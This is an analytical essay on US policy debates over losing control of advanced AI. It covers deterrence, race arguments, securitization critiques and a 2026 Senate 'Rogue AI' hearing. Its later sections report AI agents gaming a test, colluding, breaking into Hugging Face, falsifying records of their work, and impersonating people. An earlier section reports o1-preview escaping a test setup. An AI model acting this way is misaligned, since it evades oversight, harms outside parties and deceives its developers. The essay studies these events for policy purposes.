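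*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the standoff could fail if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Only the threat of a ballistic attack would then be left, which would be dangerously unstable. That threat is also hard to believe, because bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed state risks nuclear war.

Timing is another weakness. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, the recursion may not begin on any particular day, because companies hand research over to AI gradually. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, while acting early means attacking an ordinary business. The authors hope AI inspectors could one day examine a project's code and report only whether it followed the rules, but they call this speculative.

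Their preferred method, covert cyberattacks, also works against deterrence. They favor it because it does little diplomatic damage, yet they say each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A company that mistakes sabotage for a bug will fix the supposed bug and start again, so covert attacks can delay a project without deterring anyone.

### Gladstone's second plan

A month after that paper, the Harris brothers, without Beall, published a plan titled *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It sets out the problems that a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would have to solve. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who toured a data center with them. They blacked out parts of the published text.

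The project would first delay China's progress, then secure American laboratories against theft and sabotage, and only then advance toward a superintelligence that people could control. The brothers put security before speed because they believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure, because their progress also speeds up China's.

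The case that the laboratories are vulnerable is a good one. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center, and the security lead there said repairs would take at least six months. The claim that China is already inside every laboratory rests on interviews, a few public cases of theft and the inference that China would not neglect such an easy target. The claim may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

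Harris and Harris also take loss of control seriously. They describe a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1-preview found that the software it was meant to attack had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy that printed the answer. Based on discussions with 12 current or former employees of leading laboratories, the brothers report that researchers on AI control typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 percent, though people who choose to work on a danger tend to rate it highly. The brothers noticed no difference between researchers with and without a financial interest in the laboratories. This is some evidence that people aren't exaggerating the danger to win favorable regulation, but with only 12 people, the brothers could have missed a sizeable difference.

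Their project would therefore have safeguards, which the Commission's program lacked. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve the riskiest training runs. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the head of the project, and researchers who disagreed with their managers would have legal protection. The project could halt if control looked too difficult. It would build narrow tools first, and a general superintelligence only once there was good reason to think people could control it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) similarly proposes four priorities and seven safety features for AGI under direct government control.

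The 2024 plan would have restrained the companies from outside, through licenses, a possible ban on large training runs and eventually a treaty. The 2025 proposal puts the controls inside a project whose top priority is a substantial lead over China. The 2024 plan attributed much of the danger to competition between American companies, but in 2025 the brothers write that "the race to superintelligence is already on." They have also set aside a treaty for now, because no national-security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would reconsider once chips could be used to verify that a country was keeping its promises, which they think is years away.

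The brothers justify the urgency partly by citing a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value it at $275 billion instead of the usual $137 billion because money buys more in China. That adjustment makes sense for wages and construction, but not for anything China has to buy abroad at world prices. The change in Washington may also have mattered, since Trump had revoked Biden's AI safety orders three months earlier and a licensing agency had little chance of being created.

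The brothers and Hendrycks and colleagues both want America to compete and to keep control, but their security advice is almost opposite. The brothers want data centers hardened against a foreign power's spies and saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that level of protection implausible. They say it would drive away Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and make a rival more likely to attack. In a footnote, the brothers call the deterrence arrangement "potentially unstable." But they too rely on sabotage, and want offensive operations against Chinese projects from the first day. They concede that planting hidden flaws in a rival's model to buy time for safety could itself cause a loss of control.

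### Preparing without a project

Under a milder version of the argument, companies would do the development and the government would prepare. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, to a forum in the Capitol. According to the Federation's published account, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), panelists thought a Manhattan Project for AI would not work, because private companies lead the research and much of it is open and global, whereas the government ran the original project in secret.

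The panelists also doubted that the United States and China were in the same race. China's "AI Plus" strategy concentrates on getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and other industries, and panelists thought competition between companies did more than either government to set the pace. Some had seen signs of concern about advanced AI among Chinese policymakers. At the June hearing, Mahnken had said he suspected that nobody in China was discussing such concerns, but he offered no evidence.

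The forum concentrated on "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking whether AGI was near or far. These included government testing of models, channels for companies to report incidents, and war games covering a loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists also listed an office modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center to pull together intelligence and planning on advanced AI. The institute funded the event, so the broad agreement on risk partly reflects who attended.

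Two months later CNAS made a similar case in terms closer to the administration's own. Starting from the White House's AI Action Plan, it recommended making the Commerce Department's testing center the government's lead on AI risk, protecting whistleblowers, rehearsing incident response, and discussing that response with other countries, including adversaries. It called risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it," because a disaster could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

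Beall and Clark had made much the same argument to the House. The argument is the main reason to think that safety helps a country win, but the nuclear example only partly supports it. American utilities were already canceling reactors because of rising costs and slower growth in demand than they had expected when the Three Mile Island accident made things worse in 1979. AI companies were growing fast in 2025, so a single accident might do them less damage.

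### When speed and control conflict

At the House hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances. Clark replied that Anthropic did not see a tradeoff so far. He said that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, and that safe AI would sell too. The comparison works best for dangers to the buyer, because customers have less reason to pay to protect other people. Even for cars, the federal government has required seat belts since 1968.

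Later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." He thought it was too early to require verification and wanted agreed tests within a year. Mahnken agreed "absolutely" that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and said he worried more about not going fast enough.

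Beall pointed out that a race depends on relative speed, so the United States could take the time to be careful if it also slowed China. Suppose the American lead is *L* months, export controls and other measures delay China by *D* months, and making AI controllable delays the United States by *s* months. America stays ahead as long as *s* is less than *L* + *D*. With a six-month lead and a two-year delay for safety, it would have to hold China back by more than eighteen months. If China can steal the finished model, *L* is close to zero, which is the Harris brothers' reason for starting with security. But nobody knows *s*, and if no method of control works, no lead is long enough.

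The brothers accept this. They want the United States to have the choice of not building superintelligence at all if it seems unlikely that anyone could control it. But that choice is safe only if China can't build it either, so it depends on the campaign to delay China. Elsewhere they say attention to control has to be balanced with "an imperative for speed." They also consider a close finish in which China is about to succeed and American methods of control are unreliable. They begin to name one of the best things to have in that situation, but the rest of the sentence is blacked out.

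Hendrycks and colleagues put control ahead of speed. They call an intelligence recursion "currently ill-advised" and want the great powers to compete in chips, drones and the use of AI throughout the economy. Their version of the case has the fewest contradictions, but that is because it gives up the race to superintelligence, which the Commission and the Harris brothers believe China would win if America stopped.

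CNAS would postpone the choice by keeping information-sharing and testing voluntary for now and having the White House science office draft a plan to make them compulsory if the voluntary system fell short. Such a plan could save months in a crisis, but officials would still have to decide when to use it, and would have to do so while companies were warning about China.

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges the conflict most openly, concluding that efforts to promote AI adoption and competitiveness may also increase the risk of losing control. But its forum judged policies by whether they were "no-regrets" measures, a test that tends to exclude those that would force a choice between competitiveness and control. Ordering American companies to pause could not pass, because officials might well regret it if AGI turned out to be decades away.

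## Those who doubt the threat and those who reject the security framing

The commissioners, the Harris brothers and CNAS wanted different things from the government, but all of them treated advanced AI as a national-security matter, and most granted that humans could lose control of it. Some officials and researchers think that danger is imaginary, distant or exaggerated. Others think it is real but object to presenting it as a threat to the nation and involving security institutions, because they expect this to make the danger worse.

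### Speculation and present harms

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes two ways of doubting the threat. Some people see AI as an overhyped "mirage" and worry about fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. Others see it as a "normal technology," powerful but manageable, and worry that it will spread unevenly or that people will trust it too much. Murdick gave the Senate a version of the second view in 2023, when he said nobody knew how to build a superintelligent system.

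*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the fullest criticism of how Congress handled the subject. It covers 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it are serving American values. All three rely on predictions. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." Russell, who warned of extinction, also estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach argues that such claims replaced evidence while senators neglected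 existing harms such as discrimination, automated scams and pollution.

Leach chose the themes alone and illustrates them with quotations instead of counts, so the study shows that these beliefs were present better than it shows how far they dominated. It also criticizes the companies' promises more than the warnings about loss of control. Leach faults Blumenthal for assuming that a pause in AI development would never happen, although Bengio and Russell had both signed a letter asking for one. A critic of the hype can therefore want tighter limits on AI than the senators who believed it.

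Members of Congress often worried more about present problems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one member asked about government data in chatbots and another about AI-made pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action. That is close to a loss of control, though McGuire was worried about too much moral restraint.

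Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they gave people different accounts of what might go wrong with AI. The three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who had read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about current problems, and they consistently ranked bias, misinformation and job losses above extinction.

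This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about Congress, where time spent on rogue AI could otherwise go to subjects such as lending discrimination. In July 2023, though, only one of the four senators who asked questions brought up AI acting on its own, so the topic was hardly crowding out older ones. The Centre for Future Generations makes a more practical case for talking about present harms, which even people who believe the worst forecasts could accept. It argues in *From catastrophic to concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer dangers such as losing their jobs.

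### Who gains from alarm

Skeptics also suspect the motives of people who warn about the threat. A license costs a company with thousands of employees very little, but it could shut down a startup or a group of volunteers who publish an open model. Large companies might therefore welcome rules that their rivals can't meet. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI.

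The companies did ask for regulation. But Altman also told the Senate in 2023 that new laws should not stop small companies or open-source developers, and Russell, a university professor, wanted stricter rules than Altman did. In September 2026 the companies began to make sacrifices for caution. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release a new one. A skeptic could reply that a slowdown hurts each company much less if its competitors slow down too. Four subscribers to AI services alleged in court that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating in this way.

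Some people who put winning the AI race first also have a financial interest in AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese domination "the single greatest risk of AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against racing to superintelligence. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI has to discount Andreessen's warning and Wang's ad as well, but these financial interests don't settle whether either danger is real.

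### The president's "hoax" and who changed position

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster." He compared the warnings with those about climate change. That day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

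Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, implying that AI leaders' motives were suspect. This fits badly with the theory that they wanted regulation because they would profit from it. He also said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had in fact temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. If the president has to stop AI companies from doing harm, the danger is not entirely a hoax, and the question is whether he should do it by rule or by personal judgment.

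House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency session to regulate AI, though he did not call the risk imaginary. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that he said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into one, and that he called China "a threat to every single American." He preferred that members sit down with AI executives. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disagreed and called for a special session. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, had made a similar case to Johnson's before a House subcommittee in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *China's AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025) reports that Thierer said the United States should preserve the freedom to innovate if it wanted to stay ahead.

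Trump acted differently by the end of September, though it is harder to tell whether he had changed his mind. On 19 September he promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth in any way. Ten days later he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, so Trump could sign it without giving up his objection to regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

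The clearer changes came from company heads who had already accepted the risk and now thought it much closer. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that autonomous systems were a long-term concern, but he now worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman, when asked about extinction in 2023, had talked about jobs, but he now wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." In Congress, Nathaniel Moran went from urging victory in the AI race to co-sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, but he and Lieu introduced the bill only two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, so they had probably started work on it before the disclosure.

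### What securitization theory predicts

Those who accept the danger but reject the security framing draw on a theory from international relations called securitization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes it as a process in which someone with authority presents a thing as a threat to the survival of something an audience values. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take urgent measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Success depends on persuading the audience, whether or not the threat is real. In the Gladstone plan, for example, the writers were the speakers, government officials were the audience, and the measures included an emergency power to halt all advanced AI development.

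The theory predicts secrecy. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their plan, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt information that companies hand over from freedom-of-information laws. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests how secrecy could reinforce itself. People who work with AI models every day know what the models can't do, but once a government moves development behind a security perimeter, fewer people have that experience and abstract threats become easier to believe. The theory also predicts military control, since governments that see AI mainly as a security matter are likely to look for military uses for it.

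The third prediction, rivalry, matters most here. Speakers can present AI as a threat to humanity or to one nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers had failed to deal with earlier threats to humanity. Sears concluded that when the national framing prevails, governments put their own power ahead of everyone's survival. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies this to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China. It calls the essay "performative," meaning that its vivid account of an unavoidable contest helps bring the contest about.

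Warnings about loss of control competed with arguments about the race with China for the support of the same officials, and Johnson's answer to the calls for an emergency session shows how the race argument could win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more generally that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible case against meaningful regulation. Its evidence includes companies' 2025 responses to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), considered the competition real but said people used the story of a race "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding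 state laws.

In the usual form of securitization theory, the state gains exceptional power, but here the exceptional measure is to leave companies alone. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that talk of an arms race and of speculative catastrophes has let AI developers replace the strict safety thresholds used for nuclear and defense systems with looser ones of their own.

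### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic argument against a race is in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). It argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence, if true, would make the race self-defeating.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding and destroying an enemy's missiles before launch. The other assumption is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. If China did not understand this, it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race.

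If both assumptions hold, the first danger is war, because China might attack an American project to stop it, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argued a few months later. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not know what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It might not know about the project, but one that large is unlikely to stay secret. Or it might expect to win the race, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

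The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the first assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system able to overpower every army would be the worst one to lose control of. The sudden leap that creates the advantage would leave researchers little time to develop methods of control, and competition would push governments to fund capabilities instead.

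The third danger is that if American democracy won the race, as Kuiken wanted, it might not survive. Even if the Americans avoided both war and loss of control, whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, and that a race, which demands speed and secrecy, would leave no room for public oversight.

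They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their explanation.) If a government thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent, so inspections would not have to be anywhere near perfect to justify it.

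The result depends on that 2. If racing alone were worth 9, *q* would have to be above 50 percent. If it were worth 12, racing would be better no matter what the other side did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, as many advocates of a race believe it is. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a treaty would not last, because governments alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could be fatal.

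Another example from Katzke and Futerman shows how hard restraint could be. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build it. To change that choice, inspections would have to lower the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, unless the risks of war and a coup made racing look worse. For a president who puts the chance of losing control near zero, even very good inspections might not be enough. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on governments believing in the danger, which Trump's posts denied.

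Katzke and Futerman argue that verification would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general. Inspectors have trouble with technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see. They concede in a footnote that this could change if algorithms become efficient enough or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

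Their argument doesn't apply to anyone who wants a lead in AI for economic reasons and doesn't expect a decisive military advantage. They acknowledge that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The assumption that the advantage would be decisive is also open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But they point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count, so two countries could both enter a war expecting to win.

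### Whether anyone else can act

Defenders of the security framing mainly reply that only security institutions have the authority and money to act in time. In Congress, responsibility for AI is scattered across committees that rarely act together. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that the federal government already prepares for terrorism, military conflicts and pandemics, and proposes similar planning for AI.

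Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer to manage AI through ordinary policy, but they accept part of this reply. They think a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can start an international effort, and that domestic action may lead to international action. Countries gave up biological weapons programs for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty banning them. Similarly, a rule that made American companies protect their models from Chinese spies would also keep those models from terrorists. This is a good argument for measures that make every country safer, but not for measures meant to put one country ahead.

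The word "only" is also too strong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups the most advanced AI with nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical" sectors, and civilian agencies regulate the other two in the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard the reporting rule in Biden's executive order as ordinary politics, similar to what drug makers and airlines already accept. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Gladstone's proposed licensing agency comes close to this, so Gladstone had some reason to use the language of security.

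### What studies of the framing have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested how presenting loss of control as a national-security threat, rather than an ordinary regulatory problem, affects opinion or policy. The closest is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, which concerns military AI. Researchers told Americans that a US-China arms race in AI was beginning, then randomly assigned some of them to read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third made the same point by quoting Stephen Hawking on the good of all people.

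Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The nationalist article changed little, possibly because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was under way. The experiment therefore can't show how the race framing affects people who haven't heard it. It also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for military investment and support for cooperation with China, so many people saw no conflict between them. A newer survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares rules that put safety first with rules that put innovation first, but it does not vary the security framing.

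Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and the press. "Militarization" accounted for 10.67 percent of the labels in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, and 1.60 percent in Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation" accounted for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. This fits the theory that security bodies look for adversaries while civilian offices look for rules. But the researchers compared documents written for different purposes, and they did not measure whether the language changed any policy.

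In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about leading but were no more worried about China taking the lead, which suggests that the worry comes more from feelings about China than from knowledge of AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. The results differ at least partly because RAND asked how much the lead mattered, while Change Research made people choose between the lead and safety.

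## Is loss of control already happening? The 2026 incidents and the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing

For three years, the debate over loss of control was mainly about AI systems that nobody had built. It gained a real case in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned tasks, broke into another company and falsified some of the records of what they had done. It is less clear whether humans had lost control of the agents, because OpenAI could probably have switched them off at any time but did not know that it needed to.

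### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. In early July OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in, which the test's designers had not intended.

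Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave senators the main figures, which Liu reported. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the incident, explains how a test became an attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were running at the same time. One set up the message board on 8 July, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. Their main project was to find a trick that would earn any agent a passing score. One agent handed out hundreds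 of assignments. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

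The agents also tried to hide the cheating. They expected the scoring program to read the record of their work, so they spent days looking for ways to fake or delete parts of it. They had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool. An agent could have passed by handing in an answer obtained by cheating, so the attack on another company was unnecessary for the agents' own purpose.

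The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, 12 percent joined the message board and 7 percent took part in the attack. Both shares would be smaller if there were "tens of thousands" of agents, as Wijk and colleagues wrote. But agents that never found the board had no chance to join the attack, and about 58 percent of those that found it took part. This suggests that isolation did more than training to keep the others out. However, the agents that reached the board were often already looking for a way to cheat, so the rate might be different for agents doing ordinary work.

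Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. IAPS called the incident the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target by itself and carried out an attack from beginning to end.

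### What the investigators could see

METR's team of three researchers, including one from the safety organization Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They had more than a thousand long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, but the researchers said they had marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

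The investigators also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and said this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stood by their conclusions. Few investigators admit such worries, and the report deserves more trust for it, but a regulator with the power to demand records would not depend on invitations.

The investigation's biggest limit was its scope, because OpenAI left out earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Kokotajlo told senators that this was like being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death and blocked from asking about the other escaped dinosaurs. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer noted that the law did not require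 OpenAI to publish so much detail.

### The disclosures that followed

By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had used invented human identities to deceive people.

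On 4 September Reuters reported another OpenAI incident, in which agents had taken over an old German-language website in May and used it as a message board for working on their tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) said that they had also impersonated one of the site's administrators. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quoted Reuters as saying that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps." Moody put the delay at many months, which is hard to reconcile with an incident in late May that became public in early September. Even a delay of a few weeks would matter, because OpenAI may have been keeping this incident quiet while it was receiving credit for its openness about another.

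By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their most advanced models hacking outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call. A METR report published before the attack on Hugging Face had documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies.

These disclosures show that the problem is not confined to one laboratory, but not how common it is or which company is worst. A company that looks carefully and reports what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the September hearing, raised the same concern when he said that many incidents might never become public.

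### Who came to the hearing

Senators from both parties had already written to OpenAI, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and Blumenthal set an earlier deadline in a separate letter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

Hawley also invited Altman to testify on 30 September, but he did not attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Altman's absence meant that nobody at the hearing could say under oath what OpenAI had known about its agents before July, or why it had stayed quiet about the German website.

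None of the five witnesses listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) was working for a company that builds the most advanced models. Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, lead organizations that test those models. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette is an executive at Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers.

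### What the witnesses asked for

Painter told the subcommittee that lawmakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. He called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the most advanced models can do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Soon after the July incident, METR had proposed that companies log cases in which agents defy their developers and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Investigators would examine why the agents acted as they did, as well as which security hole they used.

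Kokotajlo wanted the law to require companies to show outsiders their incident logs and how much computing power they spent on safety research (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

His other request was more drastic. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and he proposed cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent. This fivefold cut would probably slow progress by less than fivefold, since researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. He told senators that if the companies meant their recent promises to go more slowly, progress toward automated AI research at both should visibly slow down.

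Kokotajlo saw the problem as urgent because automated AI research could involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so in July. That implies hundreds of thousands of agents, with people relying on the agents' own explanations to understand what they were doing. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He also said that the models in the July incident had gone through some safety training and had reasonable-looking scores on behavioral tests. If so, those tests did not predict what the models would do once they could work together.

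Hobbhahn concentrated on testing and asked Congress to require "embedded evaluators," independent researchers with the same access as employees, who would study a model throughout its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had explained why the day before. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, but the July incident happened much earlier in development, so testing only the finished product could not have caught it. The 2023 proposals from Altman and Amodei have the same problem because they relied on tests before release.

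He also wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable. Wijk and colleagues had relied largely on that reasoning to explain why agents had joined the attack. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they did not fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet and called training another model to translate "very brittle."

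Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, supported his claim that capabilities were outrunning safety research with a test of how much Claude could speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is rapid improvement on one task that matters for automated AI research, but the test does not measure how willing or able a model is to deceive people.

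Apollo's business is testing models, and it also offers monitoring software, so Hobbhahn's proposals would probably bring it work. That doesn't make them wrong, and OpenAI has since tried a version of the main one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let six Apollo researchers work inside the company for four months. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits on its work publicly. This is far more access than METR's team had, but it is voluntary, and Apollo works under agreed restrictions that an employee might not face.

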